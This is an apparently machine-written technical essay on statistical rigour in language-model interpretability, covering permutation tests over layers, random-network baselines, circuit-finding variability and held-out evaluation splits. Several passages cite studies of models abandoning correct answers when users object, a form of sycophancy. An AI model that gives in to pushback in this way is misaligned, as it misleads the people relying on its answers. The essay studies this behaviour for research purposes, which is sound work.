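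Layers are not independent, because the residual stream at layer 16 largely repeats its contents at layer 15. Suppose every pair of layers has the same correlation ρ between their scores. Each score is then the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a layer-specific part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part raises or lowers all the scores equally, so only the layer-specific part affects which layer scores highest, and the expected best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, it falls from 2.0σ to 0.65σ. In a real network, neighbouring layers correlate strongly and distant ones less, so the bias will usually fall between these two values. Heads probably share less than layers do, since each head computes its own output.

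Correlation between layers' scores makes the best layer's margin smaller, but it does not make a run of high-scoring layers more convincing. When the part their scores share happens to be high, all 30 layers score well together, so ten neighbouring layers with an AUROC above 0.6 may amount to little more than one observation.

### The maximum-statistic test

An analyst rarely knows ρ, but she doesn't need it to measure how good the best score tends to be when there is no real effect. She can use a permutation test, which neuroimaging researchers have long applied to voxels. *PERMUTOOLS* (2024), a software package, traces the method to work published in 1993, including a book by Westfall and Young. For the 30 layers, the test works as follows.

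1. Run the real search and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels within groups. Each claim has a confident and a hesitant wording, so toss a coin for each claim and swap its two labels if the coin lands heads. If the labels record what the model did, shuffle them among exchanges about the same question, as Aamir and Bin Adil did. Shuffling across questions would also erase the difference between easy and hard questions, and the real search might then beat the shuffled ones merely by detecting difficulty.
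3. Rerun the whole search with the shuffled labels: refit the direction at every layer, score every layer, and keep only the best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count how many of the 999 shuffled searches did at least as well as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. If 12 did, the p-value is 13/1,000 = 0.013.

*Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on statistics for brain scans, explains that a search produces at least one false positive exactly when its highest score passes the threshold. The method therefore takes the maximum score from each shuffle and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these maxima, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%. Each shuffle applies to all layers at once and leaves the activations unchanged, so the null distribution preserves the correlations between layers.

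Each shuffled run must repeat the search. If the analyst picks layer 17 and then shuffles labels only at that layer, she compares the best of 30 real scores with shuffled scores from a single layer, which biases the test towards finding an effect.

Using a pointwise threshold is the same mistake. A layer passes if it beats 95% of its *own* shuffled scores, which on noise requires about 1.64σ. With 30 independent layers, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 79%. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to about 15%, still three times the intended rate. Among 1,920 heads, about 96 will pass by luck.

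Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 30 layers it requires p < 0.05/30, or about 2.94σ. That is almost exactly right if the layers are independent, since the 95th percentile of the maximum across layers is then 2.93σ. But if the layers have a correlation of 0.9, that percentile is only about 2.2σ. On 100 prompts per class, a layer with an AUROC of 0.60 would then pass the maximum-statistic test, which requires 0.59, but fail Bonferroni, which requires 0.62. *Speeding up Permutation Testing in Neuroimaging* (Hinrichs, Ithapu and colleagues, 2015) explains that Bonferroni can greatly reduce a study's power because it ignores the dependence between tests.

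The test can show that a high score is weaker evidence than it seems. In the smallest Qwen model in the trivia experiment, the best of 336 heads had an AUROC of 0.742, which only equalled the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima.

*Accelerating Permutation Testing in Voxel-wise Analysis through Subspace Tracking* (2017) distinguishes weak control of false positives, which holds only when every layer is null, from strong control, which holds for any mixture of null layers and layers with real effects. According to *PERMUTOOLS*, the maximum-statistic method gives strong control, so the analyst can name the individual layers that pass instead of claiming only that some layer has an effect.

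Because the method uses one threshold for every candidate, a few heads with erratic scores can raise the threshold beyond the reach of steadier heads. *New methods for multiple testing in permutation inference* (2019) describes the same problem for voxels whose statistic varies less than the rest. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes a partial remedy, which is to convert each score into a p-value for its own location and use the smallest p-value in place of the largest score.

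Shuffling is also valid only if the labels are interchangeable when there is no effect. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* warns that successive brain scans of one person resemble each other, so researchers may have to treat each person as a single unit instead of shuffling that person's scans.

The amount of compute needed also matters. With a probe, the analyst can store the activations once and refit the probe as often as she likes. An intervention requires running the model again each time, so one search over 30 layers and 200 prompts takes 6,000 runs, and repeating the search for 999 shuffles takes about six million.

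Finally, the test yields a p-value but does not correct the inflation in the winning score. A layer can have a p-value far below the threshold and still have a smaller true effect than the one reported.

### Comparing with a random network

Correcting for the number of tests would have removed the active voxels in the dead salmon, but it would remove only one of the two results in the corresponding experiment on a language model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports correlations with film-review sentiment in a random BERT. These came from a search over every combination of layer and principal component, and according to the paper they would probably not survive correction. But a simple probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

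Neither held-out data nor a maximum-statistic test would remove that second result, because the probe's accuracy is not due to chance. A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that activations produced by "terrible" tend to go with bad reviews. It would be a mistake to conclude from this accuracy that the network computes sentiment.

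The paper sorts such failures into four kinds, and correcting for multiple tests helps with part of one.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The finding changes with the sample, seed or settings, or the analyst ignores how many tests she ran | Error bars, and correction for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, for instance when no single direction carries much of the effect | Reporting how much remains unexplained |
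| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Different interventions, or a narrower class of explanations |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The analyst measures what a probe can read and reports what the network uses | Often, comparison with a random network |

The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of these, and illustrates it with a toy network. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An analyst looks for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour when she sets everything else to zero. A alone, B alone, and both together all do so perfectly. All three answers have zero error, so more data cannot distinguish them. Preferring the smallest still leaves a tie between A and B, but intervening on each node separately distinguishes all three.

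The paper proposes a test against random computation to address the mismatch between measurement and claim. The analyst runs the same method on B networks with the same architecture but random weights. The p-value is again (one plus the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) divided by (B + 1). Twenty random networks are enough to get a p-value just under 0.05 if none of them scores that well.

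In one experiment, researchers trained sentiment probes on 1,000 review sentences, using each layer of a trained BERT and of 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. The later layers came closer to a distinguishable difference. When probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random copies.

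The test can also give a positive result. In Pythia-160m, a linear map from the token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates of named places. Passing these embeddings through random layers lowered that share to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model's explained variance was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random ones, so it had learned something about location beyond what the embeddings contained.

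Shuffling the labels shows what the procedure finds when activations and labels are unrelated, while randomising the weights shows what it finds when the activations carry information about the input but the network has learned nothing. An analyst can protect either comparison from selection bias by searching all the layers for each shuffle or randomisation and keeping the best. For a mediation claim, however, a random network is a fairly weak baseline. It produces no sensible pattern of agreement for a direction to mediate, so a trained network can beat it even if the analyst hasn't found the right direction. The paper calls the correction of dead-salmon results a low bar.

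### When reasonable settings give different conclusions

Everything so far assumes that the analyst knows which options she searched. But she makes many choices by settling on one option without trying the others. Finding out how much these choices matter requires running the alternatives.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts who used the same circuit-finding tool on the same model would file the same documentation. A circuit is a set of connections between a network's components that is supposed to account for a behaviour. Automated tools find one by scoring connections and keeping the best.

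Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 possible connections in this analysis, using the two-name sentence completion task that Sutter and colleagues also used. Every option came from a published implementation, including seven ways to score connections and seven ways to ablate them. Five of the ablation methods need a corrupted input, which could be made in four ways, and the other two do not, giving 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. With two prompt variants and five random seeds, this makes 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches. Combining each search with four evaluation metrics and three thresholds to decide how large the circuit should be gives 18,480 specifications.

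One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, leaving 15,840 specifications. In 52.3% of these, no circuit satisfied the threshold rule, so Mahale discarded them and kept 7,561. Only 0.3% of the specifications using the metric for damage from removing a circuit were discarded, compared with 78% of those using the metric for how well the circuit performs alone. The damage metric therefore accounted for 52% of the results instead of the intended quarter.

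To compare conclusions, Mahale wrote a fixed program that turns each circuit into a statement about where in the network the behaviour arises (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate, which is the chance that two randomly chosen specifications give different statements, was 73.2%. The maximum possible with the nine statements that occurred was 88.9%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of the specifications and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28%, so an analyst who expected either answer could have found defensible settings that produced it.

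Much of the 73.2% flip rate comes from circuit size, which depends heavily on the settings. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of equal size gave 38.2%, so the discovered circuits contain some information about location, but not enough to make analysts agree. Fixing the evaluation metric alone lowered the full flip rate from 73.2% to 59.4%, and fixing the seed made almost no difference.

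The 27.1% seems the fairer measure of disagreement about mechanism, but it also includes differences that arise because some settings change the question. The connections that the model cannot do without may not be the same as those that suffice. Because specifications were discarded unevenly, both rates describe the surviving specifications rather than the balanced grid that Mahale designed.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different interpretation of such variation. The study kept the method fixed and varied the input. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a meaningless sequence, and the words came either from one of four bands of frequency in the training data or from a mixture of the bands. Five Pythia models, five conditions and three repetitions produced 75 circuits.

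In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of the connections found in either. Two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%, so the low overlap between bands doesn't show that the model handles rare and common words by separate mechanisms. Connections that appeared in just one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the connections common to at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and that differences in structure alone are weak evidence of different mechanisms.

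To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. They confirmed by ablation in six of these transformers that the two rules used separate components. Connections specific to one rule then gave no benefit on the other.

If the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable in the same way, the flip rate would reflect only which of several equivalent circuits the tool selected. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits get the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, almost exactly what their accuracies alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

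That answers the objection only in part. Accuracy at the smallest circuit size was about 51%, close to chance for a choice between two names, and a third of the surviving circuits were of that size. Circuits performing at chance will not agree on which examples they get right, whatever mechanism they came from. Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78% to 93% on individual examples, but those figures are also weak evidence, because their circuits averaged between 88% and 96% accuracy in the models concerned, and two circuits that made independent errors at those rates would agree on 79% to 92% of examples. Their case depends on the transfer between bands, which is much stronger evidence.

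The two findings are compatible. Changing the input under one method produced interchangeable circuits, while changing the method, in a different model and on a different task, produced circuits that mostly were not interchangeable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) also suggests that the method matters a great deal. Two scoring methods gave circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, whereas one of those methods gave circuits for two different tasks with an overlap of 0.56.

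Two candidate directions at different layers are not necessarily rival explanations, because the residual stream may carry the same information through both layers. Before claiming that the model uses two mechanisms, an analyst should test whether each direction has the expected effect on the prompts that produced the other.

### Choices that leave no trace in the results

A results table usually shows the layers or heads an analyst compared, but seldom the smaller decisions, any of which she could have changed after an unwelcome result.

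Analysts can also choose the token position and fitting method after seeing the results. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), an earlier study of models that give in to users, found no adequate direction using a difference in means at the last token, and it acknowledges that this negative result applies only to that method and position. An analyst who then tried three more positions and found a direction at the fourth should likewise acknowledge that her positive result applies only to the position she selected.

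In steering experiments, the analyst can also choose the dose, or steering strength, after seeing the results. Larger doses change more answers until the text breaks down, and the analyst decides where that happens. If she picks the dose with the largest effect on the test prompts, she has searched the test data again, even if she calls it calibration.

The wording of a prompt can create a finding by itself. In earlier work on Llama-3.2-1B, Aamir and Bin Adil compared one emotional objection with one plain objection, each a single sentence, and found that the emotional one overturned correct answers much more often (odds ratio 4.0). When they used five wordings of each, the odds ratio was 0.86 and the difference was no longer significant.

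Exclusion rules and judges can interact. In the same project, another language model graded the replies, and exchanges it marked as unclear did not count as reversals. When one of the researchers regraded 200 exchanges by hand, he agreed with the judge on 81%. Of the 12 replies the judge had called unclear, seven contained a plainly correct answer. He also disagreed with the judge more often on plain objections (31%) than on appeals to authority (12%). This gap could be due to chance, but it would matter in a comparison of the two. An analyst who rewrites the judge's prompt after seeing which condition came out ahead can change the result of such a comparison without changing the model.

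Software details such as numerical precision also belong on the list. In that experiment, the order in which a program went through the questions changed the permutation thresholds by up to 0.02. The way ties are broken can matter as much. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compared the top-ranked attention heads of two versions of a model. The overlap was high when a fixed rule decided between heads with equal scores, but it fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

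Combining thirty layers, three token positions, four doses, two exclusion rules, three judge prompts and two levels of precision gives 4,320 analyses. Most of their results will be strongly correlated, so the best will fall short of the roughly 3.6σ expected if they were independent, but the analyst has to run them to find out by how much. The maximum-statistic test can include every option she has written into her code, but not those she dropped after glancing at a plot, because no program can repeat that decision on shuffled data. She has to either fix those choices before the results exist or test the final version on prompts she did not use to develop it.

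## Separating discovery data from evaluation data

The analyst can guard against bias from both fitting and selection by splitting her prompts into discovery and evaluation data before she sees any results. She uses the discovery data to find the direction and make every other choice about the test. She doesn't look at the evaluation data until those choices are final, then runs the test on them once and reports the result, whatever it is.

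The researcher fixes the direction and the test procedure before she opens the evaluation data. Let S be everything she settled using the discovery data, and let δᵢ(S) be the change in behaviour that the intervention produces on evaluation prompt i. If the evaluation prompts are a fresh sample, the average of δᵢ(S) is an unbiased estimate of the effect of S on prompts of that kind, and the usual standard error applies. This is true whether she tried three settings or 4,320 on the discovery data. If a careless search produces a poor direction, the evaluation result will be poor too.

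The rule covers every data-dependent choice that affects the test, including the token position, the dose, the judge's instructions, the wording of the prompts and which questions to exclude. She may drop evaluation questions that the model got wrong before anyone objected to its answer, provided she wrote down that exclusion criterion earlier and applies it without looking at the effect of the intervention. If she replaces z with an average, the average should come from prompts outside the evaluation data.

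Suppose a researcher gets a disappointing result, halves the dose of her intervention, and reruns the test on the same evaluation data. She has now used that data to choose the dose, so she can't also use it to test that choice. She can report the original result or collect new prompts to test the revised version. In *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, Fafchamps and Labonne (2017) propose that political scientists remove the temptation to reuse test data by having an independent third party split the data at random and keep the test half until the analysis is final.

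Researchers can also rotate which data they use for discovery and which for evaluation, but a claim about one particular direction requires a single split. *The Confidence Manifold* used cross-validation to measure how well its probes classified answers, but a single holdout for steering, because the steering experiment tested whether one specific direction affects the output.

### When a third part is needed

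Suppose the analyst has fitted a direction at each of 30 layers and wants to keep the best. If she ranks them on the prompts she used for fitting, she may reward overfitting, as the least-squares probe for birth years showed. If she ranks them on the evaluation data, the winning score is biased upward. She therefore needs to fit the directions on one part of the data, pick the layer on a second part, the validation data, and test only that layer on the evaluation data.

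The selected layer's validation score is usually too high to serve as a test score, because the layer was selected partly through luck on the same prompts. In the earlier example of 30 independent layers without signal, the selected layer's AUROC of 0.58 would fall to 0.50 on average on the evaluation data.

She doesn't need the third part if she has nothing to choose, for example because she fixed the layer in advance. She can also choose the layer by cross-validation within the discovery data, which uses fewer prompts.

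*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) needed to split its data into four parts. It studies Pythia models early in training, when they do worse than chance at the two-name completion task because some attention heads copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

1. On a selection set, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time. They kept a head only if this raised both the probability of the correct name and its margin over the competing names.
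2. On a validation set, they ranked the surviving heads and froze the list.
3. On a third set, in which no name repeats, they computed the average output of each frozen head, to use as its replacement.
4. On the evaluation set, they made the replacement and measured its effect.

The last two sets shared no names or sentence templates. In the released 160-million-parameter model, replacing the 21 frozen heads raised the correct name's score relative to the repeated name's by 0.80 (95% interval 0.53 to 1.13).

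The researchers also had to choose a training checkpoint. Picking the one with the lowest accuracy and reporting that accuracy would exaggerate the dip, for the same reason that the best of 30 layers looks better than it is. They picked the checkpoint using one set of names and measured its accuracy using another. Accuracy was lowest at the same checkpoint for both sets.

### Authority against memory

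Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. They kept the false claim fixed and varied how authoritative it sounded. For example, they described the grass as definitely purple in one prompt and called the same claim an unverified rumour in another. In both, they then asked for the colour of the grass and compared the model's scores for 12 colours. Qwen2.5-7B followed the high-authority claims about 90% of the time and the low-authority ones about 14% of the time.

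They fitted the directions on prompts in which the claim was true, so context and memory agreed. At each of eight layers, they took the average activation at the last token over 200 high-authority prompts and subtracted the average over 200 low-authority ones. They then tested the directions on 400 pairs of prompts in which context and memory conflicted. When context and memory support the same answer, you cannot tell from the answer which one the model followed, so the directions could not be fitted to the behaviour that the test would measure.

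In the test, they swapped z between the two prompts of each pair, in both directions and at all eight layers of a run. Their measure, gap closure, is the sum of the two swaps' effects divided by the total effect of authority, so it would be 200% if each swap reproduced the entire effect. In the invented agreement example, the swaps moved agreement by 12 and 15 points out of 30, so gap closure would be 27/30 = 90%, although neither swap closed more than half of the gap.

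| Model | Gap closure (95% interval) | Average share of the gap closed by one swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% (61–75) | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% (48–64) | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% (25–37) | 15% |

Swaps along random directions had almost no effect. Stricter controls used directions built from differences between real activations, with the authority component removed. The authority directions had about seven times the effect of the best of these controls in Qwen, 2.9 times in Llama and 2.2 times in OLMo. Compared with another set of controls, which matched the overall spread of the activations, they had only 1.2 times the effect in Llama, and their advantage in OLMo was marginal. The evidence that these particular directions matter is strong only for Qwen.

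This split separates conditions but not subjects. In a later comparison with the same numbers of colour prompts, Shih and colleagues note that the 36 subjects used for fitting also supplied the conflict prompts. They selected the layers once, in Qwen, and used layers at similar depths in Llama and OLMo. If they used results on the conflict prompts to make that selection, the Qwen figure contains some selection bias, but the other two figures do not.

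A further experiment in Qwen split the data by subject. The researchers fitted everything on 36 subjects before looking at 24 held-out ones. In each layer, they started with the original authority direction and added up to three more, the main axes along which the high-minus-low differences varied among the conflict prompts. They reported mediation as the average share of the gap that one swap closes, which is half of gap closure. On the held-out subjects, mediation was 0.326 with one direction, 0.691 with two, 0.755 with three and 0.836 with four.

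The figure for one direction corresponds to closing 65% of the gap, close to the 68% in the main experiment, so reusing subjects seems to have inflated the main result very little. The second direction doubled the effect when tested on subjects that were not used to choose it.

### Why a held-out effect can fail a specificity test

Shih and colleagues then rebuilt the directions 99 times with shuffled authority labels and tested each set on the same 24 subjects. With two directions per layer, all 99 shuffled sets did at least as well as the real one. With four, 66 did. The permutation p-values are therefore 1.00 and 0.67. In another control, the researchers kept the original authority direction and replaced the added ones with random mixtures of them. The real pair's effect was 0.095 below the 95th percentile for these mixtures.

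These failures are consistent with the held-out result. In the evaluation data, exchanging the chosen coordinates changes answers about new subjects, but in the shuffled controls, directions found without correct labels change those answers just as much. Both effects generalise, so splitting the data cannot distinguish them. To support the claim that the added directions specifically carry authority, the analyst would need to compare them with directions that they had no reason to associate with authority.

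The way the directions were built suggests why the labels mattered so little. Suppose that authority shifts the activations by 3 units along one axis in the conflict prompts, and that everything else varies with a standard deviation of 1 on every axis. With correct labels, each high-minus-low difference is about 3 on that axis. The researchers subtracted the average difference before looking for the main axes of variation, which removes the 3 and leaves a variance of 2, the same as on the other axes. With shuffled labels, a quarter of the differences are about +3, a quarter are about −3 and half are about 0. Their average is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and the variance on that axis is 4.5 + 2 = 6.5. A search with shuffled labels may therefore find an authority axis more easily than one with correct labels. If so, the added coordinates may well be related to authority, but their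 success is not evidence that the labels identified them.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on a task that required copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 discovery prompts, picked the five whose removal did the most damage, and tested them on 100 held-out prompts. On average, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random sets of heads, and none of 1,000 random sets did as much damage (p = 0.001). To test whether the damage was specific to copying, Huang subtracted the damage that the same ablations did to simple arithmetic. The difference was 0.139 (p = 0.078 compared with random sets). In a larger rerun with 500 prompts, the selected heads still did more damage to copying than random sets did,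 but the difference between the two tasks fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Heads selected in the same way in a smaller model, DistilGPT2, passed both tests.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect of erasing the cue direction. This failed the study's criterion, which required the upper confidence limit to be below 50%. The shuffled edits were about as large as the real ones, so their size does not explain the failure.

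High classification accuracy on held-out items may also have little to do with the named concept. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that, on a 400-item test set, a classifier using only word counts predicted the held-out labels with an AUROC of 0.993. Any direction that tracks the format or source of the prompts would separate those classes too.

### Other kinds of item

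Held-out prompts about new subjects still have the same form as the discovery prompts and ask the same kind of question. Shih and colleagues also tested larger changes. Directions fitted to the wording of a claim, the credibility of its source, the evidence cited or the degree of consensus could each steer Qwen on prompts that used the other cues. First-person confidence was an exception, because changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered Qwen's behaviour by only about one percentage point, which leaves almost no effect to mediate.

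Another task was about what objects are made of, with 48 objects for fitting and 84 held out. On the held-out objects, directions fitted on materials closed 57% of the authority gap, while directions fitted on colours closed only 9%, against 4% for the best control. On colour questions, material directions closed 21% of the gap and colour directions closed 74%. The 74% figure has an advantage because it comes from the subjects used for fitting. The materials comparison avoids this problem because it uses held-out objects, and it shows a proportionally larger drop.

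Another experiment kept the material directions but inserted values of z taken from colour prompts. This closed 68% of the gap, compared with 8% when the researchers broke the link between the inserted values and authority. Rescaling the values to suit the new task made no clear difference, and using one average value for each level of authority worked about as well as using the values from individual prompts. The colour prompts therefore had to supply little more than a high value for high authority and a low one for low authority, which makes the 68% weaker evidence of a shared representation than it may first appear.

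Finally, they tested directions found on facts about US states on facts about countries, and vice versa. The directions separated high from low authority almost perfectly on the other task, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 at all 28 layers. Yet interchange at a single layer had a maximum effect of only 0.014 on countries and 0.038 on states, compared with authority gaps of 0.454 and 0.492. These maxima were selected from all 28 layers; at layers chosen by cross-validation, the effects were 0.001 and −0.008. The weak effect may come from the change of task, the single-layer intervention, or both, because the colour experiments changed eight layers in each run and interchange at one layer had a smaller effect there too.

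### Using the same evaluation set again

Shih and colleagues had already used the 84 material objects in an earlier evaluation when they inserted colour values into material prompts. They disclose this, and that they selected the comparisons they report from 113 measurements and 52 paired contrasts after seeing the main result. The difference between 68% and 8% is about seven standard errors, far too large for such a selection to produce. They also found a smaller difference, in which values from individual colour prompts suppressed context-following by 2.1 percentage points less than average values did. This finding is less secure because the difference is 3.2 standard errors, just short of the 3.3 that a Bonferroni correction for 52 contrasts requires.

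An evaluation set gradually becomes discovery data as each result influences what the analyst tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that a little of this influence is enough to inflate measured accuracy. They simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 noise attributes and a random label. They kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded one standard error in size in each. A classifier that summed 500 of these attributes, with the appropriate signs, was over 63% accurate on the holdout set, although the true accuracy of any classifier on such data is 50%.

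The 63% follows from arithmetic. About 500 attributes, or 5%, pass the check by chance. In the holdout set, each of them leans towards the right label by about 1.5 standard errors on average, which is 0.015 of a standard deviation. Their sum therefore has a mean of 7.6 in the direction of the right label and a standard deviation of √500 = 22.4. A normal variable whose mean is 7.6/22.4 = 0.34 standard deviations above zero is positive 63% of the time. An analyst would make the same mistake if she checked individual neurons on the evaluation data, built a direction from those that replicated, and tested the direction on the same data. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation and the bootstrap would not prevent this mistake.

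Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program through which the analyst queries the holdout set. She submits a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of prompts on which a swap changes the answer, and the program computes it on both the discovery data and the holdout set. If the two values are close, it returns only the discovery value, so she learns only that the holdout value is close to it. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more values. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

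The guarantee is hard to obtain with realistic numbers of prompts. The main theorem requires about 1.4 million independent items to answer 100 questions with an error of at most 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a variant that returns only yes or no.

A simpler bound from the 2015 paper is more useful for small evaluation sets. If the analyst has learned only the answers to k yes-or-no questions from the evaluation data, those answers could have led her to at most 2ᵏ different final tests. The false-positive rate of the test she runs is therefore at most 2ᵏ times the nominal rate. After three such answers, a final test at the 0.005 level has a false-positive rate of at most 4%. A plot of results by layer gives her far more than three bits of information.

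The same problem arises when different people share a data set. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, simulated 100 successive tests on data with no real effects and almost always got at least one false positive. They argue that tests on the same data need correction even when they are run by different people or at different times, since otherwise researchers could avoid the correction by waiting between tests or asking friends to run them. One remedy starts with a total error allowance of 0.05 and assigns each test half of what remains, which leaves the tenth test a threshold of about 0.00005. Another divides 0.05 by the number of tests so far, which gives the tenth test a less strict threshold of 0.005 but lets the total error rate rise to as much as 15% over the ten tests.

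In practice the damage may be smaller than these simulations suggest. *OpenML*, a review of ten years of a platform for sharing machine-learning data sets, says that repeated reuse might cause this kind of overfitting but that there are no known cases. This is somewhat reassuring for large benchmarks of predictive accuracy, but less relevant to an evaluation set of 100 prompts, where chance differences between candidate directions are much larger.

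An analyst who can keep generating prompts can check her results as often as she likes, provided her intervals account for the repeated checks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts confidence sequences to interventions on networks. These intervals remain valid at every sample size simultaneously, so she can stop as soon as the answer is clear. They are also wider. In the simplest version, the 95% interval after 1,000 prompts is ±0.095, compared with ±0.043 for an interval fixed at that sample size. A version that adapts to the observed variance needed 102 prompts to establish that a set of 13 heads in GPT-2 recovers at least 90% of the model's behaviour on the two-name task, while the simplest version needed 1,875. The guarantee covers one quantity that she specified in advance, not the best of many candidates.

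### What splitting costs

Dividing 200 prompts in half weakens both the search and the test. In the earlier example, where the true class means are 3 standard deviations apart, fitting the direction on 50 prompts per class instead of 100 reduces the gap on new prompts from about 0.9 standard deviations to 9/√(9 + 164) ≈ 0.7.

Splitting the data also reduces the test's power. Suppose the true indirect effect averages 12 percentage points across pairs, with a standard deviation of 50 points. A test at the 0.05 level detects this effect 67% of the time with 100 pairs, but only 40% of the time with 50.

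Fafchamps and Labonne call lost power the main potential drawback of splitting and advise against it when data are scarce. In their simulations, a split sample with over 3,000 observations detected an effect of 0.2 standard deviations more than 80% of the time. The analyst recovers some of the lost power by testing fewer hypotheses on the test half. With 30 layers, a Bonferroni correction on the full sample requires an effect of 3.14 standard errors, while a single layer on the test half requires only 1.96. Halving the sample divides the effect, measured in standard errors, by √2, so the split test is more powerful if the discovery half picked the right layer and the effect is below about 4 standard errors on the full sample. Anderson and Magruder (2017), in *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries*, describe an improved method that achieves 90% of the rejections of the best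 possible plan written in advance when the hypotheses are all of a similar kind.

Researchers who study networks often don't need to split a small sample, because they can generate more prompts. Huang generated 500 copying prompts from a list of common words and ran the whole analysis in about seven minutes without a graphics processor. There is little reason to test on only 50 items for a task like that.

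New subjects and sentence templates are harder to find than new prompts, and prompts that share a subject or template are not independent evidence. Shih and colleagues could write hundreds of conflict prompts, but all their colour prompts in the split by subject came from 60 subjects, and few other things have a colour that everyone agrees on. In *Copying Before Suppression*, some of the main intervals are based on only three or four groups of templates. Another experiment in the paper, with six to eight templates, measured an effect of 0.412. The 95% interval was 0.370 to 0.455 when the researchers resampled only the items, and 0.313 to 0.518 when they also resampled the templates. More sentences from the same templates would narrow the first interval but do little to narrow the second.

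## Why related items must stay on the same side of the split

An evaluation set guards against circularity only if its prompts are new in the respect that matters to the analyst's claim. If she randomly splits her 200 prompts in half, nearly all 20 subjects will appear on both sides, and the evaluation set will contain rivers, names and phrasings that the direction was fitted to. In this example, prompts about the same subject form an item family, but the common source could also be a question, a template, a translated text or a system prompt, and one item can belong to several families.

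### What a family carries across the split

Suppose the activations have 4,096 entries and again play no part in the model's answer. Each entry has variance 1, but half of that variance now comes from the subject, so all ten prompts about a subject share the same random offset. The model agrees with every claim about ten of the subjects and with no claim about the other ten. The analyst puts five prompts per subject in discovery and five in evaluation, then computes D, the difference between the mean activations for agreement and disagreement.

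1. Each class average contains ten subject offsets and 50 prompt-specific parts, so its entries have variance 0.5/10 + 0.5/50 = 0.06.
2. The entries of D have variance 0.12, and its length is √(4,096 × 0.12) ≈ 22.2.
3. The evaluation prompts contain the same subject offsets, which contribute 4,096 × 0.10 ≈ 410 to the dot product of D with the gap between the evaluation classes.
4. Along v, the evaluation classes are therefore 410/22.2 ≈ 18.5 standard deviations apart.

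None of the evaluation prompts were used to build v, yet the false gap is 18 standard deviations, compared with nine in the earlier example, because each class now contains ten independent subjects instead of 100 independent prompts. With an effective dimension of 50, the gap would be about 2 standard deviations and the AUROC about 0.92. On 20 new subjects, the average gap is zero in both cases.

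The same problem affects interventions. Suppose prompts differ in how they respond to a push, as in the earlier optimisation example, and half of that variation comes from the prompt's subject. If the discovery and evaluation halves share subjects, a direction optimised on the discovery half shifts the score by about 9.2 on the evaluation half, but by about zero on prompts with new subjects.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured this kind of leakage with a probe that predicts from Llama's activations whether the model has answered a question correctly. Their data set has several questions about each person. The probe's AUROC was 0.765 when they kept each person's questions together and 0.904 when they split the questions at random. Their text gives the first figure as 0.730, which would make the gap larger. They also switched from five-fold testing to single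 holdouts, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. A second detector, based largely on how the model's preference changes when keywords are removed from the question, gained less than one point from the same switch to random splitting.

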